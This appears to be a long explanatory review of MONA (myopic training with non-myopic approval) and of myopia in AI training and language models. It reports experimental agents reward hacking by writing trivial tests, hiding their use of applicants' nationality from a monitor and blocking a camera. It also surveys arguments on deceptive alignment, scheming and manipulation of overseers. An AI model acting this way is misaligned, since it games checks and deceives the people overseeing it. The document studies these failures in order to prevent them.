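The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from which arrows the diagram contains. The result rests mainly on the assumption that later events do not affect approval. If the overseer waited to see the results before approving, the diagram would need an arrow from later events to the approval, and the incentive would return. Even under this assumption, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. The theorem is also only about what training rewards, which might differ from what the trained network pursues.

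### How much approval can teach

Farquhar and colleagues offer a proof that limiting an agent to learning one step at a time does not by itself rule out any level of performance. Suppose the approval for each action equals the return that the best possible policy would collect afterwards. The MONA sum then equals the sum that ordinary training would reach with perfect optimisation, so the action that maximises it is optimal.

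It is less reassuring about safety, because "optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. If the reward contains a mistake, the optimal policy exploits it, and an overseer who gave ideal approval in this sense would approve every hack that increases the reward.

In the second theorem, the expert may be far from optimal, and approval for an action is now the return the expert would collect by taking over after it. Suppose that in some state the expert usually takes an action worth 2 immediately and 5 later, for a total of 7. Another action is worth only 1 immediately but would let the expert collect 8 later, for a total of 9. A perfect imitator of the expert takes the first action, while a MONA agent takes the second. Switching actions wherever it helps never lowers the expected return, so the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

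Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitation gives none. The gain comes from the expert's ability to recognise good actions they would not have thought of. Lindner told Filan that he often sees excellent research proposals from students that he would never have thought of himself, and he expects agents to benefit from that kind of feedback.

In the online discussion, a reader asked whether it would be simpler to let the overseer choose the actions if it is an AI model. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, answered that the agent's true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so it ended up better than the model it started as. In the loan experiment, the starting model also monitored the agent. The comparison is less clear in the coding experiment, because the researchers had told the agent, but not the model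 that graded it, to program badly.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The coding experiment imitates a developer who cannot reliably check a program and depends on the agent for part of the check. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. In the first step, it read a short programming problem and wrote ten test cases, each an input with the correct output. In the second, it wrote a program to solve the problem.

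A separate, fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to consider how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They prompted the agent to be a "bad programmer" because Gemini could already solve such problems, which would have left nothing for training to improve.

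The hack is to write tests that are correct but trivial. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. To take invented numbers, suppose thorough tests score 1.0 and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring length, ordinary training favours the trivial tests, because they earn 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 in total and the thorough tests earn 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80. MONA trains the first step on the test score alone, so it favours the thorough tests, which earn 0.10 rather than 0.08.

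Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds. The ordinarily trained agent earned more of the reward it was optimising, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. After about 500 training steps, this agent, when asked to sort a list, would write the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submit a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it submitted programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both agents tried this kind of hack during training, so the MONA agent did not succeed simply because it never found it.

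Filan asked Lindner why an agent trained with MONA doesn't learn to write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that if trivial and thorough tests scored the same, training would push the agent towards neither, and the kind it wrote would depend on its initial habits. In practice, the grading model probably gave fuller tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not try a version that rewarded correctness alone.

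The grader's preferences cannot fully explain why MONA avoided the hack, because the agent still learned the hack under ordinary training with the same grader. But MONA does seem to need either a grader with a mild preference for honest work or an agent that starts out inclined towards it. Lindner thinks most people would have this preference, since ten identical tests look strange even to someone who cannot say what is wrong with them. This is plausible for hacks with a peculiar first step, but MONA would reinforce a first step that looked better than honest work.

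### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second experiment tested whether an agent would appear to follow a rule while breaking it. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A fixed copy of the model checked each summary and imposed a penalty of up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality.

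The researchers built the data so that breaking the rule would increase the reward. They marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the marks at random. They then made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Nationality therefore always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

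With ordinary training, the agent's performance over five seeds rose well above 0.4, while the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The agent's performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions even though the monitor penalised almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

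Farquhar and colleagues warn more generally that when developers train against a monitor, an agent under ordinary training may learn to avoid detection rather than the unwanted behaviour. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. The experiment supports this warning less directly than it first appears to. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention it. The monitor therefore probably did not cause the concealment, although it did fail to prevent the behaviour.

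Farquhar and colleagues also tested how far this was a multi-step hack. They gave the agent's summaries to a fixed model that had not trained on the task and let it decide the loans. Early in ordinary training, the agent's own decisions had little advantage over the fixed model's, so the hack depended mainly on the summary. The agent came to rely on its two steps working together only later in training.

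MONA might not keep nationality out indefinitely. Its second step is still rewarded for correct decisions, and therefore for using any trace of nationality that a summary happens to contain. Lindner conceded to Filan that stronger training might cause this, though he thought it much less likely if the agent had to convey more than one binary fact.

### A box in front of the camera

Both language-model tasks have only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid based on researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2015 idea. An agent moves around the grid and can push two boxes. A hole is in one corner, and a camera points at it from the other end of the row. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. The camera then detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box, and then push both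 boxes into the hole.

Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended solution returns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the hack returns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An episode lasts at most fifty steps, so step penalties can total at most 0.50, which is less than the second box adds. An agent that counts reward over the whole episode will therefore always prefer the hack if it can complete it.

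The researchers first trained a separate policy to push in exactly one box. They then set the approval for each action to the return this policy would collect from the position it leads to. Suppose the agent is 8 steps from finishing. A push towards the hole leaves 7 steps, so its approval is 0.93. A push towards the camera's line of sight leaves perhaps 9, because the one-box policy would have to come back from the detour, so its approval is 0.91. The agent therefore pushes towards the hole. The approval contains no credit for the second box, because the one-box policy would never push it in.

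With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon lengthened, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack was short. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent stayed safe at longer horizons because the hack took longer to produce reward. To choose a safe horizon this way, a developer would need to know the length of the shortest hack, which nobody would know in a real task.

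Good approval in this test came from a policy that already solved the task, so the researchers also tried adding random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to be competent, but the horizon at which hacking began hardly changed. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour with noisy approval. Removing approval made the agent less capable, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

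As Lindner acknowledged, random errors are an easy test because they are unlikely to favour the particular moves that set up a hack. People's errors tend to follow patterns, which might favour those moves.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network instead of an exact calculation and got the same result over ten runs. They then started MONA from a network that always hacked. This network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a fresh network took to learn the intended behaviour. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as steer an agent away from finding one.

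### Six ways to construct approval

The experiments so far used approval that did not depend on outcomes, but an overseer who wants a more capable agent has good reason to take some outcomes into account. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally after the agent's action, and approves if the action would help. The agent can learn only what fits into a plan the overseer could carry out.
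2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This asks less of the overseer, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
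4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on what happens there. The agent can still learn any hack that works in the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards just as ordinary training would. Nothing of MONA's benefit remains.

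The researchers tested a form of the fourth construction on the loan task. A fixed model read the agent's summary and decided the loan, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Although training was still one step at a time and the agent could not cooperate with its later self, nationality began to affect the decisions again. Because the approval depended on the fixed model's decision, the agent had an incentive to write summaries that led the model to the rewarded answer.

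A prediction market could fail in a similar way without anyone finishing the task. Traders might notice that a summary gives away nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bet on it. The overseer would see only the high price and approve. Filan described the general pattern in conversation with Lindner. An overseer will not approve the first step of a hack if they don't foresee the reward, or if they foresee it and understand how the agent would get it. They may approve the step if they foresee the reward but not how the agent would get it.

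Lindner agreed, but thought this combination unlikely in a person who thinks through a plan. Filan replied that it might arise whenever an agent hands work to something else that pursues a target, such as a company or another program. The overseer can be confident that the target will be met without knowing how. Lindner accepted that approving on this basis brings the outcome reward forward into the approval, and said that the team had no general method for avoiding it. Such delegation is common in business, so the case may be less unusual than it sounds.

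### Approval from a learned model

An overseer cannot personally judge millions of actions, so a practical version of MONA would probably use a model trained to predict approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to test this. Heath, an independent researcher, repackaged the public code for the gridworld and added several ways to produce approval, including models that learn it from examples.

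Heath began with data the DeepMind team had released from its own neural-network runs. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm what the original data contain, but they are not an independent replication because they do not come from new training runs.

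For learned approval, Heath trained two simple statistical models on sample moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time and did neither the rest of the time.

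This could mean that learned approval prevents hacking but makes the agent somewhat less capable, or only that the agent had barely learned anything. Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes. Blocking the camera and then moving two boxes takes more skill than moving one, so an agent that usually fails at the easier task would rarely manage the hack, whatever its incentives. With longer training, it might become competent and either stay honest or start to hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the approval signal may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

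Most settings also had only one run, so nobody knows how much the 11.9% would vary with a different random seed. A useful comparison would be ordinary training with the same small budget. If the model trained that way did not hack either, the zero would not be evidence that the approval prevented hacking.

Even a clear success would have left a problem unsolved. A model that estimates the probability of a hack needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks, but MONA is meant for situations in which people cannot recognise hacks.

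### The propaganda novel

In a 2020 criticism of short-sighted training, Richard Ngo argues that the approval itself can teach an agent to manipulate its overseer. In his example, an agent writes a propaganda novel but may produce only one paragraph at a time, as a precaution. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and a detailed enough prediction would be as persuasive as the novel itself. Training then reinforces the habit of planning to manipulate the overseer, even though no reward is passed back from later steps.

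One objection is that the overseer might predict the novel only in outline, which would be too vague to persuade anyone. Ngo answered that an overseer with such vague predictions could not train a very capable agent. To approve the right bolts for a rocket months before launch, the overseer has to predict the design in detail, and Ngo thought engineering depends on exact details more than persuasion does. If so, an overseer that could teach an agent to build rockets could also predict the novel in enough detail to be persuaded by it.

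Shah replied at the time that mistakes in approval usually do less harm than mistakes in reward. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest. A small mistake in approval usually leads to a somewhat worse action. If a berry-gathering agent started to take over the world to gather more berries, the overseer would see this and disapprove. Ngo objected that an equally watchful overseer could penalise the same behaviour under ordinary training.

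Shah and Ngo traced much of their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often do this, using habit and rules of thumb. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps because it would have AI assistance. Ngo thought that estimating consequences would be unavoidable for new and difficult tasks.

In a reply five years later, Lindner accepted that a manipulative novelist could earn the highest possible approval under MONA, but he saw little reason for training to produce one. The example starts with an agent that already plans far ahead and wants to manipulate, whereas training changes a network through small adjustments, each of which has to raise the reward for a single step.

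Filan then offered a case in which they might. An agent that designs chemicals accidentally makes one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines enjoying it and approves of the chemical more as a result. Each slightly more intoxicating chemical then earns slightly more approval. Lindner had no argument to rule this out. He thought the overseer had let an imagined outcome replace a judgement of the action, much as real outcomes do in the constructions that use them.

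This seems right, and it partly supports Ngo's point. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval shows on a small scale that approval can introduce far-sighted incentives even when training itself is short-sighted. The replies are most convincing when the overseer asks whether each step makes sense, and less so when the overseer predicts the final result and asks only whether it would be welcome. Developers using MONA could choose either kind of overseer, and the second is likely to produce the more impressive agent.

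### What MONA does not prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Agents sometimes did this, and the penalty for long programs was meant to discourage it. Flattery is also a single-step hack, since it needs only one reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation.

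That argument depends on the size of the step, which the developer must choose. A step might be one click, one message or an hour of work. Lindner advised using the largest step within which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a highly capable system, that step might be very short, so the overseer would have a great many steps to judge.

This training also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the route to a disastrous hack might look best to the overseer at every step. The agent would then follow it without any incentive to reach the end. They had hoped to prove that a shorter horizon at least makes hacking less likely, or that a longer one always raises the return, but a simple counterexample rules out such claims. In it, an agent chooses once between two paths, each with three rewards.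 Lindner described the rewards to Filan as roughly 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower.

| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice | Return over all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

By luck, the agent that looks one step ahead does as well as the one that sees everything, while an agent that looks two steps ahead does much worse. A short-sighted agent could also start a hack by luck, because the first step is rewarded immediately, and then need only a short horizon to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is far less dangerous than deliberate search, because long-term plans that look good but are harmful should be hard to find by chance. Proving this as a theorem would require assumptions about which environments are typical, and Lindner said the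 team never found a set of assumptions it was happy with.

The evidence from language models also comes from two short tasks that the researchers designed to be hackable. They built another, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers reported the result in an appendix. They found more realistic tasks too difficult because reinforcement learning over many steps did not yet work well on the models available.

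In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, whose hacks people could still find and correct. They expected it to reduce performance somewhat, since an agent will not learn a brilliant move that its overseer fails to appreciate. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see a test on a realistic task, where researchers would build the best agent they could and measure how much MONA reduces performance. Shah wrote in the online discussion that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that others would take this up.

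## Why short-sighted training can leave a far-sighted system

Developers who train a system with MONA know which rewards each action received credit for, but they can't infer from this what goals the finished network has. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking, and it can produce a far-sighted system in three ways.

A far-sighted aim can survive training because it never reduces the system's reward. Part of the set-up that nobody thought of as training can reinforce actions for their later results. A network can also learn to look ahead because this helps it do well in the present. Small experiments have shown that set-ups can reinforce actions for their later results, and researchers have found look-ahead inside many language models. The claim that far-sighted aims can survive training is supported mainly by argument.

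### Aims that cost nothing in training

Suppose two agents learn to repair software, one fault per episode. One wants to repair the current fault, and the other wants as many faults as possible repaired over the next ten years. If nothing carries over between episodes, the second agent's best option is also to repair the current fault. Both agents then behave alike and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

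Suppose instead that the episodes share one copy, and that writing notes for the next episode lowers the reward in this one by 0.1. The ten-year agent writes the notes and gets less reward, so training discourages it from writing them. Short-sighted training therefore removes far-sightedness only where caring about later results lowers reward now. Keeping episodes strictly separate is sensible for other reasons, but it also removes most of the occasions on which a far-sighted aim would show.

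Richard Ngo, whose propaganda novel came up in connection with MONA, made a stronger claim in the same 2020 criticism: short-sighted training can actively favour long-range planning. If approval reflects how good an action's distant results will be, an agent has to estimate those results to earn high approval, and planning is a good way to estimate them. Ngo added a formal point. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Then M is also the long-run value of each action under this reward:

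R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

If an action has an approval of 10, the best action after it also has 10, and γ is 0.9, then R is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Far-sighted training on R and short-sighted training on M have the same best actions, so Ngo expected the same kinds of thinking to succeed in both. This equivalence holds only if the agent cannot tamper with the training.

A reader objected that the formula works for any approval values, even random numbers, and that random approval would be unlikely to produce an agent that seeks power. This seems right. The formula shows that short-sighted training can reward the same behaviour as far-sighted training, but whether that behaviour is dangerous depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Rohin Shah defended short-sighted training in that exchange but agreed with Ngo that it need not produce short-sighted thinking.

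In a more ordinary case, an agent adds one feature to a program in each episode, and a human judge scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The agent might learn to pursue a high score from the judge, which is a short-term aim, or growth in the number of users, which extends for years. As long as the judge guesses well, both aims lead to the same features and the same scores.

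### Whether training would remove a far-sighted aim

In the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) doubted that far-sightedness would last. A network probably has parameters that control how far-sighted it is, such as an internal discount rate. Gradient descent adjusts them only to improve performance in the current episode. If giving weight to later episodes slightly worsens that performance, gradient descent should gradually reduce the weight to zero.

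Evan Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning doesn't supply a discount rate between episodes for the network to learn. A network that has learned to value later steps within an episode might also value what happens after the episode ends, especially if it acts in the real world. Hubinger also thought that far-sighted agents might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. For example, "repair faults" is a simpler aim than "repair faults until five o'clock and ignore everything after that".

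Dai proposed setting the discount factor to zero within the episode as well. MONA does this, so a network trained with it from the start has less of a tendency to plan ahead that could carry over past the end of the episode. This helps less with a language model that has already been through other training, because it may have learned to plan ahead there.

Dai's argument also assumes that far-sightedness lowers reward, but Hubinger has argued elsewhere that it could raise it. Suppose training rewards correct programs, but a network has learned the goal of writing short ones and has also learned how its training works. If its goal covers only the present episode, it writes a short program, which is sometimes incorrect and loses reward. If its goal also covers short programs it could write later, writing correct ones for now serves that goal by keeping training from changing it. The far-sighted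 version earns more reward in each episode, so gradient descent would favour it.

Short-sighted training could lead to deceptive alignment in this way, but it could raise the reward just as much by correcting the system's aim instead of lengthening its horizon. Nobody knows which change would come first. Hubinger worries because lengthening the horizon might take only a small change to the network, while replacing a wrong aim with a complicated right one might take a large change. Nobody in these exchanges trained a network to test this.

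### Longer episodes and short episodes with long-range approval

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He asks whether longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely. An episode is the span over which training actually punishes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. With month-long episodes, a system learns to care about results up to a month away. It comes under no direct pressure to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years. If it does care about them, it loses reward whenever it sacrifices anything this month for their sake, though it can avoid that loss by playing along with training for its own reasons. The same is true of five-minute episodes.

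Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes raise the probability somewhat. A system trained on them has more practice in reasoning about distant consequences and better models of them. If a scheming system needs many such abilities as well as a long-term goal, longer episodes supply more of them. Carlsmith also reports a very hazy intuition that a system trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to extend its concern indefinitely. Carlsmith cannot justify this intuition and doubts that an appeal to simplicity would, since "five minutes" is not clearly simpler than "a month". Longer episodes also bring back a more certain danger, that an attempt to seize control of the reward process can earn reward before the episode ends.

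Short episodes do not avoid the problem if the overseer rewards actions for their expected long-term results, as in MONA. How far ahead the system learns to think then depends on the overseer's predictions and is not limited by the episode's length. Carlsmith points out that rewards based on predictions are also worse at distinguishing between aims than rewards based on results. For example, an overseer may judge that a plan will make a company succeed in three years but be unable to tell whether it will harm other people along the way. A reward given after three years could distinguish a system that cared about the harm from one that did not.

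This conflicts with the case for MONA, which is that an agent has an incentive to arrange results that look good if the overseer waits for results before rewarding it. Rewarding the agent sooner removes that incentive but leaves more room for an unintended long-term aim. Which danger is greater probably depends on how much the overseer can tell from the action itself.

### A selection loop that credits later results

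Training can also reward a system for the later results of its actions without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in deliberately simple tests. Its motivating example was a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, for instance because it learns only from the present step. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, so that the learner starts acting on it, even though the scoring stays the same.

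The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous move, and its reward depends on both:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by ½ in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a short-sighted agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. Under ordinary training, agents almost never failed.

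The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, and the outer loop scored agents only on their reward at the last step of each interval. Even so, many agents learned to cooperate. This became more common with larger populations (up to 1,000 agents) and with shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to select.

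This happens because an agent's present score partly reflects its own past. In a population of cooperators, an agent that switches to defecting scores ½ and the outer loop copies it. From the next round on it scores −½, below the cooperators' 0, so the outer loop starts to overwrite it. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even when the interval is a single step. Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation with a different outer loop that added up the rewards over the whole interval, and cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

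Ofer, a commenter in the discussion with Dai, described a more extreme leak. In Ofer's example, a procedure completely scrambles a network after each failed episode and leaves it alone after each success. No reward passes between episodes, but the networks that last are those that succeed repeatedly, including any that use one episode to make the next easier. Paul Christiano suggested a general check, asking whether having some property makes a system more likely to come out of the procedure. Helping later episodes clearly does in this example. Christiano saw no such mechanism in the usual training algorithms, and said that most of them are known to optimise reward within the episode, at least roughly.

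### A failure without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning in the same game without an outer loop, using a discount factor of 0 and some random exploration. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Ten of the 30 runs failed, with the agent ending up cooperating most of the time. In the failed runs they show in detail, it cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds.

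The agent could not see its previous move, so its estimate for each action mixed rounds that followed cooperation with rounds that followed defection. When an agent that has been cooperating switches to defecting, the first defection gives a reward of ½, but later ones give −½. The estimate for defecting then falls until cooperating looks better, and the agent switches back. In the failed runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07, and some failures lasted at least 50,000 steps. In the other runs, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

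To produce these failures, Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory, of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −½, and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. An agent that could see its previous move would also learn that defecting earns a higher reward in both rows of the table. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often real training would go wrong in this way.

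### The remedy and its limits

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so when one cooperates, the next one gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore raises a rival's score and no longer gives an advantage in selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With Q-learning, every run passed.

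Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit such an incentive. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable here because the copies of the service became so different that the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

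The simulation was crude, and the researchers built it so that recommendations would change users. It shows that an outer loop can increase this effect, but it is not evidence about any real service.

Later discussion has added more explanation than evidence. Hubinger distinguished far-sightedness that the whole training procedure rewards, as in population-based training, from far-sightedness that arises although nothing rewards it. On this view, the agents did what their training selected for, and the mistake was to look only at the inner part of the training. A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly argued that common reinforcement learning methods favour defecting because they reward individual actions, while selection among whole policies can favour cooperation across time. In 2023 David Krueger suggested trying the game on language models, but cooperation would be hard to interpret,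 because a model might only be imitating cooperative people in its training text.

Developers also run an outer loop when they train several versions of a system and keep the best. If they keep the version whose users are still active after a month, they are selecting for results a month away, even if the training code scores only a single reply. Choosing among five versions is much weaker selection than overwriting hundreds of agents thousands of times. It may be too weak to matter, but any statement of the system's optimisation horizon has to include it.

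### Three kinds of short-sightedness in a language model

Pre-training looks like the most short-sighted training in common use, since the network predicts one token at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) separates three properties that people confuse: whether a model thinks about the future, whether training optimises it only for its next prediction, and whether the model ignores the effects of its own output.

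A pre-trained model can still reason about the future. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply several moves later. Pre-training also optimises a model's predictions jointly. Language models are transformers, networks that process every position in a text and use a mechanism called attention to pass internal results from earlier positions to later ones. Training adjusts the earlier processing to help the later predictions as well, so a model may make a slightly worse prediction at one position in exchange for better ones later.

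Pre-training does make a model ignore the effects of its output, because the text it predicts already exists. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a network that has to predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so the second task would be easier if the network could pass along the ninth number, 34. It could do this by answering 55.0000000000034 to the first question. Training would not teach this trick, because the text supplies the true tenth number before the second question, whatever the network answered. The network learns to prepare internally for later predictions, but not to change its output to make them easier.

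*How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that this protection partly fails when models train on model-written text, because a model's output can then influence what it later has to predict. The protection disappears in reinforcement learning on whole replies or tasks, where the model's earlier words become part of its later input and can change the reward.

A model that ignores its own effects can still carry out a far-sighted plan by predicting what a far-sighted person would do, such as someone preparing a coup. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that such actions are meant to gain power for the simulated character, not for the model. This distinction offers little reassurance if the model is running as an agent and its predictions are actions, because the plan can continue for as long as the model keeps simulating the same character.

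### What a myopic transformer loses

Language models often compute information before they need it. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training may have shaped the model to do this because it helps later predictions, or it may be a by-product of computation that helps predict the next word. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first possibility pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs, and introduces a training method that rules out pre-caching.

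A language model's total loss, the error that training reduces, is the sum of its losses at each position, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. How the network processes position 3 affects ℓ₃ directly. It also affects ℓ₄, ℓ₅ and later losses, because later positions read the internal results from position 3. Ordinary training adjusts the network based on all these effects, while myopic training uses only the effect on ℓ₃. Later positions still read the earlier results, but myopic training treats those results as fixed when it reduces the later losses, so it doesn't reward the network for preparing for later positions.

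Wu and colleagues first tried both methods on an artificial task that requires preparation. Each position holds a random number x. The correct answer is usually x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer network cannot easily compute ten sines at once, but it can do well if each position computes and stores its own sine in advance. At p = 0.01, any one stored sine has only about a 10% chance of being needed, yet the ordinary network learned to compute them. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network. Answering zero every time gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic network had learned very little.

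The difference on real text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has 124 million parameters. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic network gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary network at the start of a passage, where it did not need prepared information, but fell behind as the passage went on. Most of what small models carry forward therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

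Larger models appear to prepare more. In tests on the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training reduced performance more as model size increased. Wu and colleagues did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models that had already undergone ordinary pre-training. Part of the performance loss may therefore come from disrupting what the models had already learned. In a post, janus describes a similar trend in informal experiments with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The performance loss was minimal at the smallest size and increased from there, but the post gives no figures.

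Even the myopic transformer is short-sighted only about its own later predictions. It can still model how a chess game will continue if this helps it predict the next move.

### Planning a rhyme

The clearest evidence that ordinary language models look ahead comes from poetry. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model was much more likely to choose another rhyme, and it changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

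That study covered a few examples in one private model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal states at the ends of lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted that average from the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's internal state at a single position in a new poem. The second line then usually ended in the new sound, about as often as the model rhymed without this change. The words before the rhyme changed too. One model's line went from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

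They also tested for planning without this interference. They took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply an ending. All the models chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading towards it. Some of the models had received only pre-training, which means this kind of planning does not require rewards for whole replies.

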